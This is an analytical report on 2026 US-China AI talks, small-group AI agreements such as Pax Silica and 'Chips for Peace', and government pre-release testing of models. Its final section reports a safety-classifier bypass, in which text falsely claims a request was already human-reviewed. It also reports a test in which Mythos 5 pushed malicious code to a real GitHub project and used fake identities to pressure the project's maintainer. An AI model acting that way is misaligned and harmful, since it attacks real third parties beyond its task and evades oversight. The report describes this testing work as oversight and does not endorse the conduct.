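President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed an agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without describing a protocol. Both statements are in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI.

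The September agreement went further. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had spent the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington trying to agree on an incident channel with Chinese officials. The AI discussions took place within the economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The negotiators could therefore trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, although the published outcomes show no sign that they did.

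The two governments then published separate accounts, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their AI passages. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" for the same dialogue and channel and lists the next exchange as "in November 2026".

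The difference over the date hardly matters. The disagreement over what to call AI is also small, but it is more revealing because the two governments could not describe even this part of the agreement in the same way. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing replied that it respected the American wording, but its own list of outcomes kept "AI".

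The channel would need a definition of an incident and named officials to answer it, but neither account provided these. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count as an incident. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how the first government would convince the second that it was not attacking.

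The channel was not operating by mid-November. Reuters' sources, cited by VOA (2026), said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact may be enough for a slow-moving dispute, but in a fast cyber incident officials need to know whom to call at any hour and what information they may share.

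Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's report of his remarks after the summit covers military AI and chips but not testing, so the exchange may not have taken place.

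Bessent reported that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said but too general to confirm a specific military commitment. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

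Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both considered at least minimal safeguards a good thing. When a reporter asked what those safeguards would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The table separates what both governments put in writing from what only one of them reported, and from what was working by late November.

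| Subject | In both governments' texts | Reported by one side | Working in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, from September | The US spoke in May of a "protocol" on non-state actors | Leaders and senior officials discussed AI |
| Incident channel | Yes, from September | Bessent and He discussed an emergency mechanism | Not as of mid-November |
| Exchange of testing practices | Not in the September texts | The US expected it in Shenzhen | Unconfirmed |
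| Humans in military decisions | No | The US reported it after Shenzhen | No public procedure |

The next opportunity was the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, in Florida on 14–15 December. In early December Trump and Xi still expected to meet there, according to an AP report carried by Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, so the meeting had produced no AI outcome by then. Trump and Xi also had trade issues to settle, since tariff cuts remained unfinished and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States had stripped down the wider G20 agenda by July and cast the summit as a backdrop for Trump and Xi, according to sources in Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

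### Why the two sides agreed on so little

Putnam's theory plausibly explains why the agreement is so vague. Each government could accept a dialogue without defeating its domestic opponents, whereas defining an incident would have forced decisions about what to disclose and which agency was in charge. Vague terms fall within more win-sets (the sets of agreements that could win domestic approval) than precise ones do. They also let each government describe the deal in its own way at home, which perhaps makes it more willing to defend the deal. But vagueness causes difficulty later, when officials who support different versions have to operate one channel.

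There was opposition in both capitals. Around the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In November Bessent played down differences between his Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he had voiced them himself. Three days before Shenzhen, Commerce tightened the rules on advanced chips and on renting them remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States and nine partners had also just signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, which prompted Beijing to criticise closed groupings.

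In China, Lee saw a split between security officials, who wanted to use American chips only as a short-term stopgap, and those who wanted faster development. In safety talks, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and model evaluation methods, according to a summary of her views in the aisafetychina newsletter. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and proposed narrow work on clearly shared risks. Neither scholar speaks for the government, but Cai's condition is close to a demand that China help write the frameworks. A testing exchange in which China only received American methods would probably not meet it.

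Domestic politics may still explain less than this suggests. The September understandings needed no Senate vote, and there is little public evidence that Trump used opponents at home as a bargaining threat, since his own views were restrictive enough. Bessent explained China's interest differently, telling CNBC in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in this lead gave him more freedom to talk, but considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, a change in the technological balance could affect the talks more than a change in either side's domestic coalition.

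The American offer to exchange AI test methods is compatible with Trump's speech at the APEC summit, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Exchanging methods does not require either country to delay a release or let a foreign inspector in. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's in its headline.

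The combination limits what the exchange can achieve. Better tests help a government recognise a dangerous model, and the government may act on the results for its own reasons. If it decides to release the model anyway, the other side can't appeal to anything in the September agreement. Xi could call for safety cooperation while giving up little, since no text obliged Chinese developers to do anything either.

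### What companies contributed

Company heads attended several of the meetings. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI travelled to Beijing with Trump, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. Lei Jun, head of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, took a selfie with Musk at the banquet there (WOKV, 2026). Huang also attended Trump's state dinner in September, which CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described as full of American technology leaders.

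Attending the dinner is weak evidence of having taken part in the negotiations. The published accounts name government officials, chiefly Bessent and He, as the people who worked on the incident mechanism. Companies may have advised them privately, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in chip sales, but this does not show that any company wrote the AI terms.

Companies' influence on the agenda is easier to see. Besides Mythos, OpenAI's admission that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites gave governments a concrete reason to create a way to report incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that stricter regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China. He also warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed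 media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. According to ChinaTechNews.com, both governments later softened their language, but their first reactions show that a company's safety proposal can easily look like its home state's strategy.

Stopford and Strange's triangle also shows a gap in the incident channel. OpenAI or a Chinese developer will often know about a misbehaving agent before its government does, so the channel can carry an early warning only if each government has arranged with its own developers what they report and how quickly. The September texts contain no such arrangement. A few days later, American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and auditors, which could help, but it does not bind anyone in China.

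### Public support

Voters can influence these agreements indirectly by changing which terms a legislature will accept. After the November midterm elections, in which Trump's party lost seats, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her position would support much stricter international terms than Trump's would, but one legislator's statement is a poor measure of what the public wants.

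Survey results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a trade-off. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When asked how AI should be regulated, about three-quarters favoured international laws. Many of those countries are outside the small group that writes the terms. But a respondent could favour international laws in general without thinking about which rival would have to sign them or what their own country would give up.

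Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov ran in June 2018. The survey tested agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The second was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing with both.

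That result suggests that many Americans did not see cooperation and competition as mutually exclusive, which is roughly the position Bessent took in 2026. The survey predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, the chip controls and the incidents of 2026, so its percentages are no guide to a vote today. A president could probably defend talks with China to a public with these views. Neither survey measured whether the same people would accept a delay to an American model because of a Chinese objection.

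## Why few take part, and what happens to those left out

The talks between the United States and China left out nearly every other government. Other deals on testing and chips have more parties, but most are still small-group agreements, meaning that a few chosen parties negotiate them and other states cannot join on equal terms.

### The case for small groups, and the case against

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, defends small groups mainly for their speed. He started Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, because he wanted something more agile than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The United Nations' slow pace on AI gives his argument some support. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, passed the founding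 resolution in August 2025, and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep agreements small for testing than for trade. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. A full account of such a test would show how to break into those systems, so a government might share it with two or three allies but probably not with the 192 other UN members. This justifies withholding only the details of a test, because governments can publish the rules on who tests which models without helping an attacker.

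A small group may also be enough because few countries make the chips and the models. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal discussed below, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. American export controls on chips rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An agreement between the United States and these four would cover most of the advanced hardware.

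*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses evolutionary game theory to conclude that small, decentralised groups may help to sustain cooperation on responsible AI research. Members who choose their partners can avoid those who do not cooperate, and requiring members to give something up to join can deter free-riders, who take the benefits without contributing. The paper is about research, so its lessons for governments are only suggestive.

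A small group may leave out important states. China trains powerful models of its own, and an agreement among American allies does not restrain it. A small state can matter too, if smugglers send chips through its ports. Defenders of small groups argue that the founders can settle terms quickly and admit others later. But latecomers have to accept terms that others wrote, and some may never regard those terms as their own.

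Legitimacy is a related problem, since a minister will find it hard to defend a foreign rule to a parliament that had no say in it. A government can decline to sign a voluntary declaration, but an export rule limits what buyers can get whether or not their governments agreed to it.

Critics also fear that outsiders will form rival groups. Defenders can answer that the rivalry between the United States and China is older than any of these groups, and that a state may join groups on both sides.

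### Ten states and a shared risk

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett published a model of environmental treaties that shows why lasting groups are often small. No world government can compel states to stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this literature, gives two conditions for a stable group: no member would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used these conditions to study price-fixing cartels.

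Suppose ten equal states must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers, for instance by holding back new models until someone has tested them. A state that does so loses 3.5 units of benefit and makes every state, including itself, safer by 1 unit. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 units and gain only 1. Members of a group decide together, and they restrain their developers only if each member gains more than it loses. Three members would each lose 3.5 units and gain 3, while four would each gain 4, so the smallest group that will act has four members.

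| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | 65 |

The group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop restraining their developers, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider would not join, because it already gets 4 without restraining its own developers and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. Larger groups are unstable because any one member could leave and the others would still restrain their developers. The ten states therefore gain a total of 26 out of a possible 65.

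Now suppose that members also get a benefit they can withhold from non-members, such as access to chips. In a group of ten, staying is worth 6.5 plus the value of the chips and leaving is worth 9, so each state has reason to stay once the chips are worth 2.5 to it. The threshold is the same for smaller groups that restrain their developers, because a state gives up 3.5 and gets 1 back from its own restraint, and the chips have to make up the remaining 2.5.

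A smaller benefit can make things worse. If the chips are worth only 2, the net cost of restraint is 1.5, and restraint is worthwhile once two states take part. A third would do better outside, since the other two would carry on without it. The stable group shrinks from four to two, and the gain from restraint falls from 26 to 13. Governments are unlikely to calculate this finely, but a modest offer of chips could have a similar effect if it made a small group comfortable enough to stop looking for members.

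### Where the model fails for AI

The least realistic assumption is that the states are equal. Suppose only two of the ten have frontier developers. If either of these two shows restraint, it loses 5 and every state, including itself, gains 4. The other eight can help by checking shipments of chips. Each one that does so loses 0.5, and every state gains 0.25. The two developer states will act together, since each gains 8 and loses 5, and neither will leave, because the other would then stop. Their agreement produces a total net gain of 70, compared with 86 if all ten took part. Inequality can therefore favour a small agreement, and the other eight states get most of the benefit without joining. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, cites results by Barrett and by McGinty in which differences between states can also increase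 membership.

This example still assumes that contributions can be added together. If one unguarded port lets through enough chips to train a dangerous model, most of the 70 may be lost, and the state with that port matters as much as a developer state. A group of two would then be too small, however powerful its members.

The model also leaves out racing. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves gains only by avoiding the burden of restraint. In AI, it might also gain a lead over states that hold back. If that lead were worth 3, access to chips would have to be worth 5.5 to keep every state in the agreement. The states most likely to win a race also depend least on chips supplied by others.

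Finally, outsiders can get some of the benefit by smuggling chips or renting them remotely. If they can get two-fifths of the benefit this way, full access has to be worth about 4.2 instead of 2.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the United States extended chip controls to several countries because it feared that Chinese entities would get access there, and that many users in those countries would like to be able to prove their compliance. Chips that could supply this proof might allow a club to admit states that it now excludes.

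### Climate clubs and "Chips for Peace"

William Nordhaus applied the idea of an excludable benefit to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, only agreements with minimal emissions cuts were stable without penalties, but small tariffs could hold together a large group making deep cuts.

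A tariff brings in revenue for the club members that impose it as a penalty, so they have less reason to drop it. An exporter that withholds chips loses sales, and perhaps loses the customer to a Chinese supplier, so rich buyers in particular may doubt that the exporter would carry out the threat.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is the fullest proposal for such a club in AI. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, modelled it loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would require members to make three commitments:

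- They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks.
- Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- They would coordinate export controls and security rules to stop non-members from acquiring high-risk models.

O'Keefe thought governments were too protective of their AI industries to accept direct international regulation, so a central organisation would issue the standards and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the organisation and other members would check compliance, and powerful states would contribute their own intelligence. A state that did not comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

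Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the whole package. O'Keefe wanted the likely recipients of benefits to be in "the driver's seat" in deciding what those benefits should be, and to be well represented from the start in shaping the rest of the package. They might choose subsidised use of models, computing capacity to run them, help in adapting them to local needs, training or cash. Recipients would therefore help write the terms, which most small-group agreements do not allow.

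He also warned that a state might take the shared assets and then defect. This risk is greater with chips than with model access, but a recipient that remembers the suspension of Fable 5 may well prefer chips.

O'Keefe acknowledged several weaknesses in the plan. Chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them does more damage. Nobody knew whether states could monitor compliance at an acceptable cost. Governments might enforce the rules less strictly against their national champions or AI they developed themselves. Multilateral arms control has also often been underfunded. He left open whether to admit only democracies, but thought the scheme would be seriously weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

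*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a largely sympathetic commentary in a Harvard law journal's JOLT Digest, asked what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology, since recipients might give nothing in return or even use it against the United States. It also warned that excluded states might become self-sufficient in chips and form a rival coalition. It therefore recommended inviting states that could become technologically independent, even if they were not entirely like-minded. This fits the ten-state model, because the offer of chips works only while a state still needs them, but it also means including some of the governments that Washington trusts least.

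*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a related "Secure Chips Agreement". Participants would have to track their own chips and export large quantities of the most advanced ones only to states found to comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Exclusion would then depend, at least formally, on a state's conduct rather than its alliances. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several possible incentives for joining an agreement, including a joint research laboratory, and suggests that if the United States and China adopted a common agreement, others would have a powerful reason to sign.

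### Pax Silica

No government has adopted "Chips for Peace", but Pax Silica resembles it in membership. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but other reports say they joined in 2026. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, attended the launch as a guest, as did the EU, Canada and the OECD.

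Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the UAE and India followed early in the year. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the EU signed in June, in a week that brought ten new signatories. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Two further texts followed the founding declaration, each with its own signatories.

| Text | Signatories | What they undertook |
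|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7, later 26 | To cooperate on supply chains and try to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | To favour regulation that helps innovation, and to widen the use of AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | To protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and to set up working groups |

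None of these resembles the demanding agreement O'Keefe proposes. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories state only that they "will endeavor" to provide access. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, specify how many chips anyone will get, or provide for expulsion. Because membership requires so little, its growth is poor evidence that the group could hold together if it asked much more of its members.

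The San Francisco Declaration goes a little further by defining what the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy and digital platforms. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence for some participants, so even close partners did not all adopt Trump's term.

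The American announcement proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, uses of AI, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what the groups might deliver over the next six months. None of the groups lists pre-release testing as its subject, though the security group could take it up.

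The ten signatories of the November text were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

Pax Silica also reverses part of O'Keefe's bargain, which made safety regulation a condition of access to chips. According to MLex's summary, the June statement commits its signatories to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement probably would not stop a government from requiring tests before release, but officials who opposed the requirement could cite it.

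India shows that a state can join an agreement it did not write and have its own reasons for following it. India was absent from the launch of Pax Silica in December, and some Indians worried that the country had missed the chance to help shape chip supply chains. It signed in February 2026, after an American invitation. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, noted that a Biden-era rule had restricted India's access to advanced chips, and that Pax Silica offered access, so far without licensing requirements. He expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thought that if India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so by its own choice, as it had with Huawei in telecoms, and not because Washington asked. India might then do what the drafters wanted without their having to persuade or pay it.

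Europeans disagreed about what signing the Pax Silica declaration meant. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented signing as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, an opinion article in infoLibre, called it an advanced form of vassalage, though it acknowledged that the declaration was not binding. A declaration that requires so little is hard to describe as vassalage, but the critics had a point about who set the agenda.

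### Trusted partners and the EU's search for Mythos

G7 leaders met at Evian in France in June 2026, days after the American order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the sidelines, some of their representatives talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, diplomatic sources told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

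If the partners are countries, their governments can probably bargain over the conditions and decide which of their agencies use the models. If they are companies, Washington could approve a French bank or a German power firm and leave the French or German government out of the arrangement. Before the order, Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

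The EU wanted access to Mythos to study its implications. According to Stanciuc, only a few countries, including Britain, were initially allowed to evaluate it, and EU institutions openly demanded access. Washington had meanwhile alternated between export controls and giving allies wider access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos defensively.

The EU joined Pax Silica on 23 June, and the declaration names frontier models among the technologies on which partners should work together, but European allies were still pressing for access in early July. The June order does not explain why the EU joined, because its member states had already given preliminary consent at the start of that month, as XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reported.

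By December Europe had responded with plans to build more at home. Eight companies, including the French developer Mistral and the Dutch firm ASML, pledged joint projects that would add computing capacity and chip design centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) also reported about 30 projects from 80 other companies, worth over €3 billion in total. That sum is small compared with the cost of frontier data centres. Europe's best bargaining asset may be ASML, which O'Keefe describes as the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced AI chips require.

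### The testing network and the United Nations

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, but membership does not give them access to any particular model. The EU, for example, had to ask for access to Mythos.

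China was not a founding member of the network. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) discusses having American and allied institutes negotiate standards directly with China. The paper suggests this could be particularly useful for policies such as incident response plans, which might build trust between the United States and China. Such a group could be smaller than the network and still include China, the state whose absence matters most.

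The UN bodies include more countries but have less access to models. The scientific panel has 40 experts from many regions, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and may not prescribe policy, and the founding resolution gives them no right to examine unreleased models. The global dialogue is open to every member state, but it can only discuss AI governance, and it excludes military uses. A state can raise objections at the UN, but to find out what an unreleased model can do, it needs the developer's consent and probably the US government's.

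In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined which states took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

The second figure is less informative than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could belong to all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it leaves out UN work such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. It is also out of date, since the June 2026 statement and a new Chinese-led organisation have both brought in states that may have been among the 118.

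Helberg offers Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's approach. According to XYZ, he objects to the "digital sovereignty" that the 2024 Global Digital Compact promotes, because it can lead countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient systems. He may be right about the waste, but a government that lost access to a model overnight in June 2026 could reasonably want some duplication as a backup.

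### Rival and overlapping groups

When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity. She opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" and divisions along ideological lines, according to VOA. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it was not meant to isolate any one country.

China has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It had 29 founding members and soon grew to 37, mostly from the Global South, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. These figures are from *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that compares Pax Silica and WAICO to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. China first proposed WAICO in July 2025, five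 months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO is not simply a reaction to it.

The comparison with military blocs is also overdrawn, as the editorial partly concedes. Neither group seems to make its members choose sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in health care and manufacturing. This could change if either group began to demand something hard for members to accept, such as a ban on the other side's hardware.

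Pax Silica's members could not easily cut China off. According to International Energy Agency data cited in The Standard, China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Chipmakers need some of these minerals, so the club's members depend on China, the most important state outside it.

### Left out of what?

In these cases, "exclusion" can mean that a state has no part in the drafting, gets none of the benefits, or lacks information about the terms and how they are working.

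| Left out of | Example | What the state lacks | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | India and the founding text of Pax Silica | A chance to change terms that it dislikes or cannot carry out | Amendments, or a seat in the working groups |
| Benefits | EU institutions and Mythos | Use of the model or the chips | Published criteria for access |
| Information | Third countries and the planned US–China incident channel | Warnings, test results or the terms themselves | Onward warnings and public summaries |

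A state can be left out in one way and included in another. India took no part in the founding declaration but can receive the benefits, though it is not yet clear what they will be. The EU helped found the testing network but did not get access to a model it wanted to test. China is outside Pax Silica but would receive warnings through the incident channel, while most Pax Silica members would not.

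A state left out of drafting an agreement may still carry out its terms, as India might. A state with no share in the benefits has less to lose by ignoring the terms, though it may still want the safety they bring. Lack of information is the biggest obstacle, because even a willing government cannot act on terms it has not seen, such as those of the White House's unpublished testing framework.

Information is also usually the easiest thing to share. Admitting 20 more states to a negotiation slows it down, and giving them chips or models can create security risks. But most terms and many warnings could go to all of them with little danger if the drafters removed technical details that would help an attacker.

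## Agreements to test models before release

A government can warn others about a dangerous new model only after someone has tested it. Before a model's release, the developer chooses the testers, mostly under voluntary agreements. The developer's home state may also intervene, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026.

### What the testers receive

UK AISI tests models before and after release, and by October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Access can start while the developer is still building the model. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company's post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US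 CAISI and UK AISI*, says the two institutes received prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of the same model, from unprotected to fully protected. They could also read documents on how the safeguards worked and see live scores from the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

With this access, the testers found faults that an ordinary user would have struggled to find. For example, a classifier could miss a dangerous request if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. The testers also devised a more complex attack, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. A tester who gets the model a week before release might find the same faults, but the developer would have little time for more than a quick patch unless it postponed the launch.

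Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of models with their safeguards switched off, which UK AISI published on 1 December 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

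The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. The result is so far good evidence that the models can do difficult hacking without help, but weaker evidence that they could break into a well-defended company. Help Net Security does not report whether UK AISI ran the test before GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

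Testers may also need a record of the model's actions and written reasoning, especially when a test goes wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the attack did not succeed.

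Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that UK AISI and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October. The institute examined the model's reasoning and found that the model had frequently treated real targets as simulated. Anthropic replayed the test from a chosen point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Testers who saw only the model's final answers could have noticed the attack but would have struggled to explain it.

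### Who may publish, and who may stop a release

UK AISI publishes at least some of its results, and can do so quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it released its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. At the time, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, as Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much it leaves out.

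CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and by August Congress was asking why. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an AP story from November, also reports that the centre had no permanent head and that the White House wanted it to report informally to one of its offices. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Either way, a foreign bank or hospital that needs to prepare for a new model can make little use of results that aren't published.

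UK AISI cannot stop a model's release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee on 13 October that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now. Both statements are in Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

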